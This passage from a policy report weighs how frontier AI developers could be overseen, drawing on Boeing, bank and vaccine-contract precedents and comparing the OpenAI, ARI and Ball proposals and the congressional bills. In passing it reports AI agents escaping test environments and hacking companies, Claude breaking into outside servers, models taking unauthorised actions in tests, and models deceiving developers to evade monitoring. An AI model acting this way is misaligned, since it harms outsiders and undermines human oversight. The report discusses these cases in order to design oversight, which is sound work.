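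#### The agreement of 2021

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the case if the company kept certain promises for three years. Boeing had to improve its programme for preventing fraud, report new evidence of fraud and pay $2.51 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, including money Boeing had already paid them, and $500 million was for the victims' families.

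Boeing's fine was $243.6 million, the amount it had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. Sentencing guidelines allowed up to twice that amount. A fine equal to the gain is a weak deterrent, because a company that thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught would expect to pay, on average, only half of what it gained.

Prosecutors decided against an independent monitor, partly because they thought the misconduct was limited to a few people, so Boeing reported on its own progress. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement. According to the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing's own assessments had identified out-of-sequence work as a risk that could lead it to deliver unairworthy aircraft, but senior executives had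 prioritized moving aircraft through the factory.

#### What the breach cost

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty on terms that included three years of probation and an independent monitor, according to Radical Compliance's *A Look at Boeing's Plea Agreement*. Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected the deal that December. In his *Order*, he objected to a requirement to consider race in choosing the monitor and to Boeing's power to veto a candidate.

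Boeing got better terms after the rejection, and the agreement of May 2025 let it avoid a conviction. It agreed to pay another $243.6 million in fines and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. Instead of a monitor, it got a consultant whom it proposed and prosecutors approved. The consultant must have no financial interest in Boeing and can report suspected crimes directly to prosecutors. But the consultant may not review the company's engineering or manufacturing decisions, Boeing can reject any recommendation if it gives reasons, and the reports are confidential.

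Judge O'Connor wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He also dismissed the government's fear of losing at trial, since Boeing had signed a confession. But he granted the government's request to drop the charge, as a judge may not refuse such a request merely because he disagrees with the prosecutors.

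The families' challenge to the agreement also failed. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit treated the 2021 agreement as a contract that stopped binding both sides once Boeing broke it, so there was nothing left to challenge. The same court had told the families in 2023 that their challenge was premature, as their lawyer complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). The Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that the court refused in May 2026 to rehear the case. People harmed by an AI model could be in the same position if a government settled privately with the model's developer.

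The FAA could fine Boeing and limit its production, and the limit probably cost Boeing far more. The FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, the legal maximum, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including interference with the independence of safety officials. Boeing paid in January 2026, but the payment became public only in September, according to Air Data News (2026). After the panel blew out, the FAA also capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month.

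The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019. It later began alternating weeks with Boeing in issuing them, which the FAA (2025) described as limited delegation, and in July 2026 it announced that Boeing could resume issuing certificates. Doubts about the delegated staff had persisted in the meantime. An expert panel whose report the FAA published heard from some people who questioned whether Boeing would protect those who raised concerns.

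AI developers also test their own products, but no agency has delegated that testing to them or can take it back. The FAA misunderstood an important aircraft system despite having detailed airworthiness standards. An agency that relied on a developer's tests of a new model would have less to check those tests against.

### Vaccine contracts for the next flu pandemic

The WHO coordinates a network of laboratories that share flu viruses. Since 2011 it has asked vaccine makers that receive samples from the network to sign a contract in return. Each company must choose at least two of six options, including donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine production, reserving at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Manufacturers that use the network also contribute to its costs every year, but the duty to supply vaccines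 applies only in a flu pandemic.

A company may find such a duty easier to accept before anyone knows when it will apply or how much the vaccine will be worth. AI developers could similarly promise to give defenders early access to a model, or to lend them computing power, if a serious cyberattack occurred. The agreement would have to specify who declares the emergency, which should not be the developer or an agency that wants the model for itself.

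The WHO's contracts are untested because they cover only flu pandemics, not COVID-19, and there has been no flu pandemic since they began. If a company refuses to deliver, the contract provides for arbitration, which could easily outlast the emergency. Governments can also block delivery. In 2021 India restricted vaccine exports while its own cases were surging, although the Serum Institute of India had contracted to supply COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme. The US government could likewise prevent a US developer from keeping a promise to help Britain in an emergency, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

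Doses are also much easier to count than access to a model, because a developer could provide access late or only to a weaker version. And vaccine makers want the virus samples, while the leading AI developers can build their models without anything comparable from the state.

### Who chooses the monitor

| Agreement | Who checks | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the public sees | Main cost of a breach |
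|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Government examiners | The regulator chooses, banks pay a levy | Formal agreements and orders | Daily fines, limits on growth, closure |
| CFIUS | Agencies, often with a private monitor | The company pays, the government approves | Little, apart from some penalties | Fines, a reopened review |
| Facebook, 2012 | Accounting firm | The company does both | Redacted reports | $5 billion and a stricter order |
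| Boeing, 2021 | Boeing, reporting to prosecutors | No outside monitor | The agreement, but not the reports | More payments, no conviction |
| WHO vaccine contracts | The WHO | No separate monitor | The standard terms | Arbitration |

A compulsory levy doesn't make a supervisor independent if companies can choose between supervisors. Before 2008, US banks could switch regulators by changing their charter type. Washington Mutual provided more than a tenth of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue, and the regulator was consistently lenient towards it. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the regulator. Under the White House accord, each AI developer picks its own auditor, so an auditor known to be strict may struggle to find clients.

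Examiners who spend years at one company may also start to see things its way. In 2009, at the request of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Columbia Business School professor David Beim reviewed its supervision of banks and found that its staff were too deferential to them. Rotating examiners between companies would help, but it is harder in AI because there are few companies and each will worry about its secrets reaching a rival.

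### Secrecy and unequal terms

Bank regulators keep ratings secret partly because news of a weakness could cause depositors to withdraw their money, which might destroy a bank that could have recovered. AI developers don't face this risk. The best reason to keep a report on an AI model secret is that it might help attackers, and that risk usually falls once the developer has fixed the problem. A government could therefore publish most findings after a delay. Boeing's agreement instead keeps the consultant's reports confidential indefinitely, unless the two sides agree otherwise, prosecutors decide to release them or a law requires their release.

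Secrecy also hides unequal treatment. CFIUS has good reason to give companies different terms, since a German owner and a Chinese owner may pose different risks. But because it rarely publishes the terms, a company can't tell whether a competitor got a better deal for a good reason. The WHO also lets companies accept different duties, but they all choose from the same published list. AI agreements could similarly use public standard terms, with an explanation whenever a developer gets different ones.

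### When the state needs the company

Governments often hesitate to punish companies they depend on. In 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

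Boeing is one of two major makers of large airliners and a leading military supplier, and a conviction could have endangered its government contracts. In March 2025, two months before prosecutors agreed to drop the charge, the US Air Force chose Boeing to build its next fighter. O'Connor found no bad faith, and there is no proof that the contract influenced the prosecutors. But because the government depends on Boeing, a conviction would have harmed the government as well as the company.

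US agencies increasingly depend on AI developers in a similar way. This dependence hasn't always made the government lenient, since the Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic while its forces were using Claude. It may make enforcement erratic, with officials overlooking problems at a supplier they like and punishing one they have quarrelled with.

The caps on Wells Fargo's assets and Boeing's production suggest a way to reduce this problem, because they put pressure on the company without cutting off a service the public relied on. California's fines under its AI law are small, while the Commerce Department's export controls can take a model offline for everyone. Neither is suitable for a serious breach by a developer whose models hospitals, banks and the military use every day.

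## Who should set the obligations before a dispute arises?

A regulator can cap a developer's growth or fine it heavily only if somebody has given it that power. In June 2026 nobody had written rules for a case like Fable 5, so Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated the company's obligations while the model was offline. Developers, Congress, a specialist agency, private certifiers or the national security agencies could write such rules before a dispute arises. Another option is to write very few rules and let courts make developers pay for any harm they cause.

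### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

The economist Steven Shavell compared these approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A company that cares only about money, and expects to pay for the harm it causes, will take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution ≤ reduction in the chance of harm × what the company would have to pay

A precaution benefits society if it costs less than the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the whole harm. A developer facing liability compares the cost with the reduction in its own expected payments. The two calculations always agree only if the developer can pay for the whole harm. Suppose a $300 million security programme would cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Society would benefit, because the programme would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But a developer with $20 billion in assets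 can't lose more than that, so the programme would save it only $100 million in expected payments. The developer would do better financially to skip the programme, however large the damages a court might award.

Companies also escape some lawsuits. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals, the hospitals might never find out which one they had used. If the chance of that were 50%, the programme would be worth only $50 million to the developer. A rule requiring the programme avoids both problems because it applies before any harm occurs.

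Rules set in advance work badly when the regulator knows less than the company. If the same programme did nothing for a second developer with different systems, a uniform rule would make that developer waste $300 million on it. Under liability alone, the second developer would know enough to leave the programme out. A regulator could also overlook a cheap precaution that any engineer at the company would have suggested.

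Frontier AI developers know far more than any government about their models, and the worst accidents could cost more than any developer could pay. Liability should still work for smaller harms. One House bill, the FRONTIER Act, treats $1 billion of property damage in a single incident as catastrophic, but Google's parent company takes in about that much revenue in a day.

Shavell concluded that it is often best to use both regulation and liability. A minimum standard restrains companies that couldn't pay for the harm they cause, while liability gives companies a reason to take precautions the regulator doesn't know about. Meeting the standard therefore shouldn't exempt a company from liability, since it would then have no reason to do more.

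### The developers

Developers built the models, see most failures first and can change a test within days, which no government can match. The six signatories of the White House accord are already due to set standards for their own controls. But a company that writes its own rules benefits from lenient ones and can rewrite them when they become inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

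The usual reply is that a government can use developers' knowledge without letting them make the decision. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan published in August 2026, distinguishes between contributing to a standard and writing it. That distinction is hard to maintain when the standard depends on a measurement that only developers know how to make. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique written for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that whoever defines the benchmark for AI that improves itself also defines what counts as dangerous. A neutral statute that relies on the industry's benchmarks would in effect let the industry regulate itself. Khan proposes that the public body publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say.

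US agencies can formally involve companies in drafting rules through negotiated rulemaking. An agency forms a committee of companies, campaign groups and its own officials, which tries to agree on a draft before the agency publishes it for comment. Agencies began doing this in the 1980s, and Congress endorsed it in 1990. Supporters expected it to save time and prevent lawsuits.

In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese found little support for the claims that negotiating rules saves time and reduces litigation. The Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about 3 years for its rules in general. Six of its 12 negotiated rules were challenged in court, compared with about a third of its other significant rules. Coglianese argued that negotiation creates new disputes, such as who belongs on the committee and whether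 the agency kept to the deal.

Philip Harter, who helped develop the method, replied that Coglianese had counted minor legal challenges alongside serious ones and had overstated how long the negotiations took. Twelve rules are also a small sample, and the agency may have chosen unusual subjects for negotiation. Still, a government that invites AI developers to negotiate the rules should do so for their knowledge, without counting on saving time. Three years would be far too long to spend writing a technical standard on frontier models under either method.

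### A specialist agency

An agency can update its rules without waiting for a new statute, hire people who can test models, and apply the same standard to every company. OpenAI and ARI both want such an agency, but they would give it very different powers.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) was published on 2 June, ten days before the export controls on Anthropic. It proposes that Congress turn the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal law and displace state laws on the same risks. CAISI would become a permanent institution and, once it had enough staff, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and how it responded. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

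Khan's main objection to this rule is that an overloaded CAISI would miss its deadlines and the models would be released anyway. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of models or giving it a limited extension. An official's power to block a release can also do harm, as OpenAI found weeks later when it held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor out of the process is a legitimate aim, but points out that OpenAI's design includes nothing else that could block a release. Liability for a biological attack would apply only after the harm was done.

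Another problem is that Congress could displace state laws in a day, while CAISI might need years to develop the evaluation methods that would replace them. Khan cites as a precedent a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. If the same happened with AI, developers could spend years under neither set of rules.

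ARI would give the agency much more authority. Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but the agency would set minimum standards for those frameworks and revise the standards on a fixed cycle. Government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing teams at large banks, would check whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

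Accredited private verifiers could later take over some of the checks on whether a developer follows its framework. At first the government would do all the checks. Each developer would then choose one verifier for each type of risk to carry out checks alongside the government. Finally, the government would add a second verifier of its own choice, while still doing some of the checks itself. Only the government would ever judge whether a framework was adequate.

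Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and ARI would cap the share of a verifier's revenue from any one developer. These rules would make it harder for a developer to reward a lenient verifier. The government might not need private verifiers, however. Khan notes that governments usually rely on them when there are too many assessments for the government to do itself, but there are only about five frontier developers.

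*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the strongest criticism of a central agency. Regulators who know less than the companies they supervise tend to defer to them. Other industries may also lobby the agency to protect them from competition. Lawyers or doctors, for example, could push it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. And Congress may not give the agency enough money. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips lacked the money to do so properly, even though the controls had bipartisan support.

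ARI partly addresses this by keeping the agency's job small. Its plan covers only companies that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It also covers only severe risks, such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. An agency with that remit couldn't protect lawyers from competition. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would give critics a chance to abolish a captured agency. But nine years is a long time to wait, and the expiry date would also give developers something to lobby for.

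ARI's promise that standards will never fall below the level already set is harder to defend, because regulators in a young field will sometimes require a test that turns out to be useless. ARI says technical requirements could relax as safety research advances, as long as the public's margin of safety doesn't shrink. But researchers can't yet measure that margin, so developers and regulators could argue about every change.

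ARI also leaves open which department would do the work, though it mentions Commerce as a possibility. A regulator there would inherit the commerce secretary's conflicting roles. A commission whose members serve fixed terms, the traditional solution, no longer offers much protection. President Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members in 2025, and only two of a possible five commissioners voted on its AI policy in July 2026.

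### Competing private certifiers

Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, proposes letting several private bodies compete to do the regulator's job. A government commission would license these bodies, and each would publish its own safety standards and conduct yearly audits of the developers that chose to join it. In return, those developers could not be sued under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, when their users misused a model to harm somebody.

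Competition should encourage certifiers to find cheaper and better methods, possibly using AI to run their checks. A certifier could specialise, for example in models whose weights anyone can download. Ball also argues that suing developers is a poor way to deal with misuse. People don't sue the phone company when a fraudster uses a phone, and lawyers tend to pursue the richest defendant rather than the one most at fault. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine injury scheme.

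A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would also not cover harm that a developer's own system caused without any misuse by a customer. For example, Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from its test environment and started defrauding people. A year later, OpenAI's agents did escape from a test environment and hacked a company.

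Developers might choose the most lenient certifier, as some banks chose the most lenient regulator before 2008. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection for every company it had certified. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But with so few developers, revoking one licence might expose half the industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong. A government that depends on those companies would hesitate to revoke the licence.

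Shavell's argument also suggests that the companies least able to pay for a disaster would have the weakest reason to join, because protection from lawsuits is worth at most what a company could lose in them. A start-up with $2 billion in assets would value that protection less than Google would, even if their models were equally dangerous. For companies that did join, the protection would remove the incentive to exceed the certifier's standard, except where falling short of good practice amounted to gross negligence.

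OpenAI opposes "blanket" protection from liability, which does not rule out narrower protection. Under ARI's plan, by contrast, passing an examination would never protect a developer from being sued.

### The national security agencies

Some of the relevant evidence is secret. To judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen is dangerous, an evaluator may need to know what weapons programmes have tried and where they failed. Intelligence agencies may also know which safeguards foreign hackers are trying to get around. Access to this evidence is the best argument for the National Security Agency's role under the June executive order.

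But if these agencies also set the rules, developers could have to follow standards they are not allowed to read. The agencies are also customers, and some want models that can hack. OpenAI proposes that the agencies lend staff and data to CAISI instead. Khan warns that the necessary clearances and channels don't yet exist in usable form, and that creating them may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

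A rule can be public even when the evidence is secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a general description of the attackers a nuclear plant must be able to defeat and gives the details only to people who need them. An AI regulator could do the same with its tests.

### Congress and its bills

Only Congress can give any of these bodies binding authority over developers throughout the country. It also has a democratic mandate, and the next president can't revoke a statute as easily as an executive order. But Congress is slow. A legislature can compensate by deciding who makes the detailed rules, within what limits and by when. Congress needs to do so clearly, because US courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024.

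The broadest proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* describes a 269-page text that also covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The draft included a three-year ban on certain state laws. A group of House Democrats working on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

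On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set the detailed rules and would have 180 days to write the most important ones, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would need an annual audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards were good enough.

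Under the bill, the commerce secretary would be the only federal official who could restrict a model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would settle in advance who decides. But the secretary would also appoint the under secretary, so the official who makes the rules would depend on one who promotes the industry. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage, but the summary of the bill mentions no power to lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress might have to amend the law to cover them.

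| | OpenAI | ARI | Ball | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed standards | CAISI, working with developers | A federal regulator | Competing private bodies | An under secretary of commerce |
| Who checks developers | CAISI, auditors and certified assessors | Government examiners, later with private verifiers | The same private bodies | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest |
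| Who can stop a model | CAISI can't | The government, in an emergency | Nobody, but a developer can lose its protection | The commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| Stricter state laws on the same risks | Displaced | Allowed | Possible, though Ball prefers one federal law | Displaced in three areas |
| Protection from lawsuits | No blanket protection | None | Yes, for misuse by users | General state laws survive |

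The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar emergency power to a different department. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to be able to slow down or shut off their models, and that the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, it would have to explain how the homeland security secretary's power fits with the commerce secretary's exclusive one.

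Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the bill, telling Reason that companies might do only what such a law requires instead of competing on safety. That risk is a good reason to keep liability alongside the rules, as Shavell recommended.

In the Senate, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill in September, but fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) quotes Paul asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. To answer such questions, a bill needs to define which models it covers.

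None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January will expire with the current session. Obernolte hopes the House will approve the summer's AI legislation before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill through the House, but well short of the two-thirds needed in both chambers to override a veto by Trump.

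### The dispute over preemption

The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Its sponsors aimed the clause at California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The Act would leave general laws in place, so California could probably continue its unfair competition and public nuisance case against OpenAI.

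Trahan's new version reverses much of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. ARI suggests something similar. Deciding which law is more protective is difficult because a state might require companies to report more kinds of incident than the federal law does but give them longer to report each one.

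The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on its own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. But few of them concern the safety of frontier models, and OpenAI itself describes the three main frontier laws as a consensus with common requirements. A company that can spend billions of dollars on training can afford to comply with three similar laws. The argument for overriding state laws would be stronger if more states passed conflicting ones.

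States reply that they acted because Congress hadn't. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year ban in the Great American AI Act. One signer, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, said at a debate in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration has since tried to limit those laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law overrides state AI laws where they conflict.

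The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. An agency can sometimes override one, but only with authority from Congress, which the commission would have to show it has here.

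However, pressure can weaken or stop state legislation without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had decided the challenges to the original. Fiefia's own bill, which resembled SB 53, cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator and may try again.

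Preemption has advantages and risks for a framework that should work the same way whoever holds office. A single national rule treats developers alike wherever they are based and protects them from dozens of attorneys general with different priorities. But if federal officials favour one company or stop enforcing the law, states can act only if Congress has left them some power. The FRONTIER Act offers a sensible compromise that would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal rules. Congress could combine this with Khan's point about timing and displace state laws only once the federal standards that replace them are in force.

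### A division of labour

These arguments favour splitting the work. Congress should decide which risks and companies the law covers, who makes the detailed rules, and what happens to a developer that breaks them. A specialist agency should set and revise the technical standards, and do enough testing itself to know whether those standards make sense. Developers should propose methods and criticize drafts in public, where their rivals and outside researchers can respond. The national security agencies should supply evidence and run classified tests without writing the public rules.

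Private certifiers could add capacity later, but only once the agency can do their job well enough to catch their mistakes. It seems premature to ask them to decide how much risk is acceptable, as the FRONTIER Act partly does. The bill requires them to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest certifiers could easily disagree about that. Courts should continue to hold developers liable, including those that comply with the rules.

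The hardest choice is whether the agency should be able to block an ordinary release. OpenAI would not give it this power, while Anthropic has proposed a system in which the government would have it. People who think a disastrous release is likely in the next few years will probably accept the risk that officials abuse the power, but those who worry more about a president rewarding friendly companies will prefer an evaluator that can only publish its findings. Evidence about models' capabilities can narrow this disagreement, but people will still differ about how much they trust the government.

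How much to require now is also unclear. Detailed standards written in 2027 may be outdated by 2028, but vague ones give officials the discretion that caused trouble in June 2026. Congress could start with duties that are already easy to measure, such as incident reporting, and let the agency add technical thresholds as the tests improve. This would leave the public less protected at first, which would be a serious mistake if the most dangerous models arrive before the thresholds are in place.

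## What must the developer's obligations say?

To start with duties that are easy to measure, Congress must word them so that an outsider can tell whether a developer has complied. For each duty, the text must specify whom it covers, what triggers it, what the developer must do and by when, and who checks compliance. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, specifies most of these in some detail.

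Anthropic would have to follow these rules, because it exceeds the thresholds it proposes. But it already publishes risk reports and system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and how the company tested them, so it would have to change less than a competitor that publishes little. Its position may have changed since June. Under the framework, Congress should displace state laws only if it enacts something at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that Anthropic later drafted a bill that would have displaced a lot of state law, and that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

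The table compares the framework with California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and code of practice, and the White House accord of September 2026.

| | Anthropic's framework | SB 53 | EU Act and code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Over 10^25 FLOP, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Over 10^26 FLOP; main duties only with revenue over $500 million | Over 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Six signatories; "frontier" undefined |
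| Risks | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, automated AI research | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation | "Areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats |
| Trigger | Every six months, and some releases | Releases, and a yearly review of the framework | Crossing the threshold, release and later changes | None stated |
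| Tests | Developer's choice, for each risk | Developer's choice | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | None stated |
| Published | Safety framework, risk reports, system cards | Safety framework, a report at each release | Summaries where necessary; full documents go to the AI Office | Nothing |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None |
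| Outside check | At least one independent evaluator, who publishes a review | None required | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | An auditor the company chooses |
| Security | Programme for the whole development environment, with test attacks | Developer describes how it protects unreleased weights | "Adequate" protection, with detail in the code | Nothing on protecting weights |
| Internal-only models | In risk reports, if substantially riskier | In the safety framework, with regular summaries to the state | Mostly outside the Act | Monitoring during training |

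### Which developers and models count

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the EU's and Anthropic's thresholds but below California's.

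Training compute is a useful screen because it picks out a small number of models that deserve attention, and a start-up with a small model knows immediately that it can ignore the rules. But compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Removing every safeguard from a model wouldn't change its training compute.

The screen also misses more models as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 6 × 10^24 in 2030, below all three thresholds. In its framework, Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and accepts that a capability threshold may become necessary.

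A capability criterion would cover a model that can break into a bank's computers without help, however little it cost to train. But developers find out what a model can do by testing it, so a rule that applied only to dangerous models would not require anyone to find out which models are dangerous. It would also give developers a reason to test half-heartedly, because a model's score depends a lot on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities.

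It therefore seems best for the agency to use compute and spending to determine which developers must test their models, and then use the results to determine their further duties. The agency would also need a power like the European Commission's to regulate a model below the compute threshold when there is evidence that the model is dangerous.

Criteria based on revenue or spending use figures that accountants already check, and they spare universities and start-ups the cost of a compliance department. SB 53 relies on revenue alone, so a well-funded company with nothing to sell yet can train a very capable model and avoid the main duties. Anthropic's alternative criterion of $1 billion in research spending would cover such a company.

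Anthropic counts only "AI-derived" revenue, however, and a company that adds AI features to an existing product could argue for years about how much of its revenue that is. SB 53 avoids this argument by counting all the revenue of a company and its affiliates. Neither approach would cover a developer that copied the leaders' methods and built a dangerous model on a small budget.

### Risks, triggers and tests

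A short, closed list of risks makes a duty easier to test, though it may omit a danger that nobody foresaw. The accord's phrase "areas like" lets each company decide whether radiological weapons belong on the list. Anthropic includes automated AI research because it could speed up or worsen the other three risks. The framework's wording on how bad a catastrophe must be is weaker, because it refers to "significant death, injury, or damage" and recommends following SB 53, which sets numerical thresholds, only in a footnote.

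Many duties begin when a developer releases a model, but a developer may use its best model internally for months before then. Assessing models on fixed dates avoids this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, dates that did not depend on what any of the companies released.

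Anthropic proposes that developers publish a risk report every six months, and a system card whenever they offer the public a model that is "materially more capable" in one of the four areas or has materially weaker safeguards. Six months is a long time in this industry, and Anthropic says reports may need to become more frequent. "Materially" needs a definition. The agency could publish a set of tests, specify how large an improvement counts as material, and update both as models improve.

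A statute shouldn't name specific tests, for the same reason and because models can sometimes recognise them. But it can set conditions for a fair test. Testers should examine both the version on sale and one without safeguards, use the tools a determined attacker would have, and report how much effort they made. Anthropic's framework lets developers choose the tests but requires them to publish a summary of their methods and results.

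It also contains an ambitious standard for risk reports. A reader should be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information and reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen all the information. An evaluator with full access can test whether a report meets this standard.

### Incident reports

The EU's code gives a developer two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. Separate deadlines seem better than Anthropic's single limit of 15 days, because the authorities can do much more about a stolen model in the first few days. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours.

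The definition of an incident matters even more than the deadline. Anthropic's definition covers the theft or malicious alteration of weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. This improves on SB 53, which counts the theft of weights only if it causes death or injury.

But like SB 53, it would probably have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody as far as is known. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the lawmakers behind three state laws, calls recent cases of agents hacking companies a "warning shot". If a reporting duty begins only after somebody is hurt, developers don't have to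 report such warnings.

The definition should also depend on what the model did, not why. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". thezvi, who lists this complaint, notes that the company later walked the statement back. Whatever the cause, Claude had broken into someone else's server, and a developer can report that before it has an explanation.

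### Security and internal models

Anthropic's framework calls for security "scaled to the consequences of compromise", which is too vague to test. Its requirement for penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, is much better because it produces a result. The developer would tell the agency what kinds of weakness the testers found and whether it had fixed them. The agency could make the test more demanding by setting the task, such as giving the testers four weeks to copy the model's weights, starting with an ordinary employee's account.

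The framework also extends security duties to evaluators who receive models with reduced safeguards. Two models took unauthorised actions during the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, which shows why these duties are necessary.

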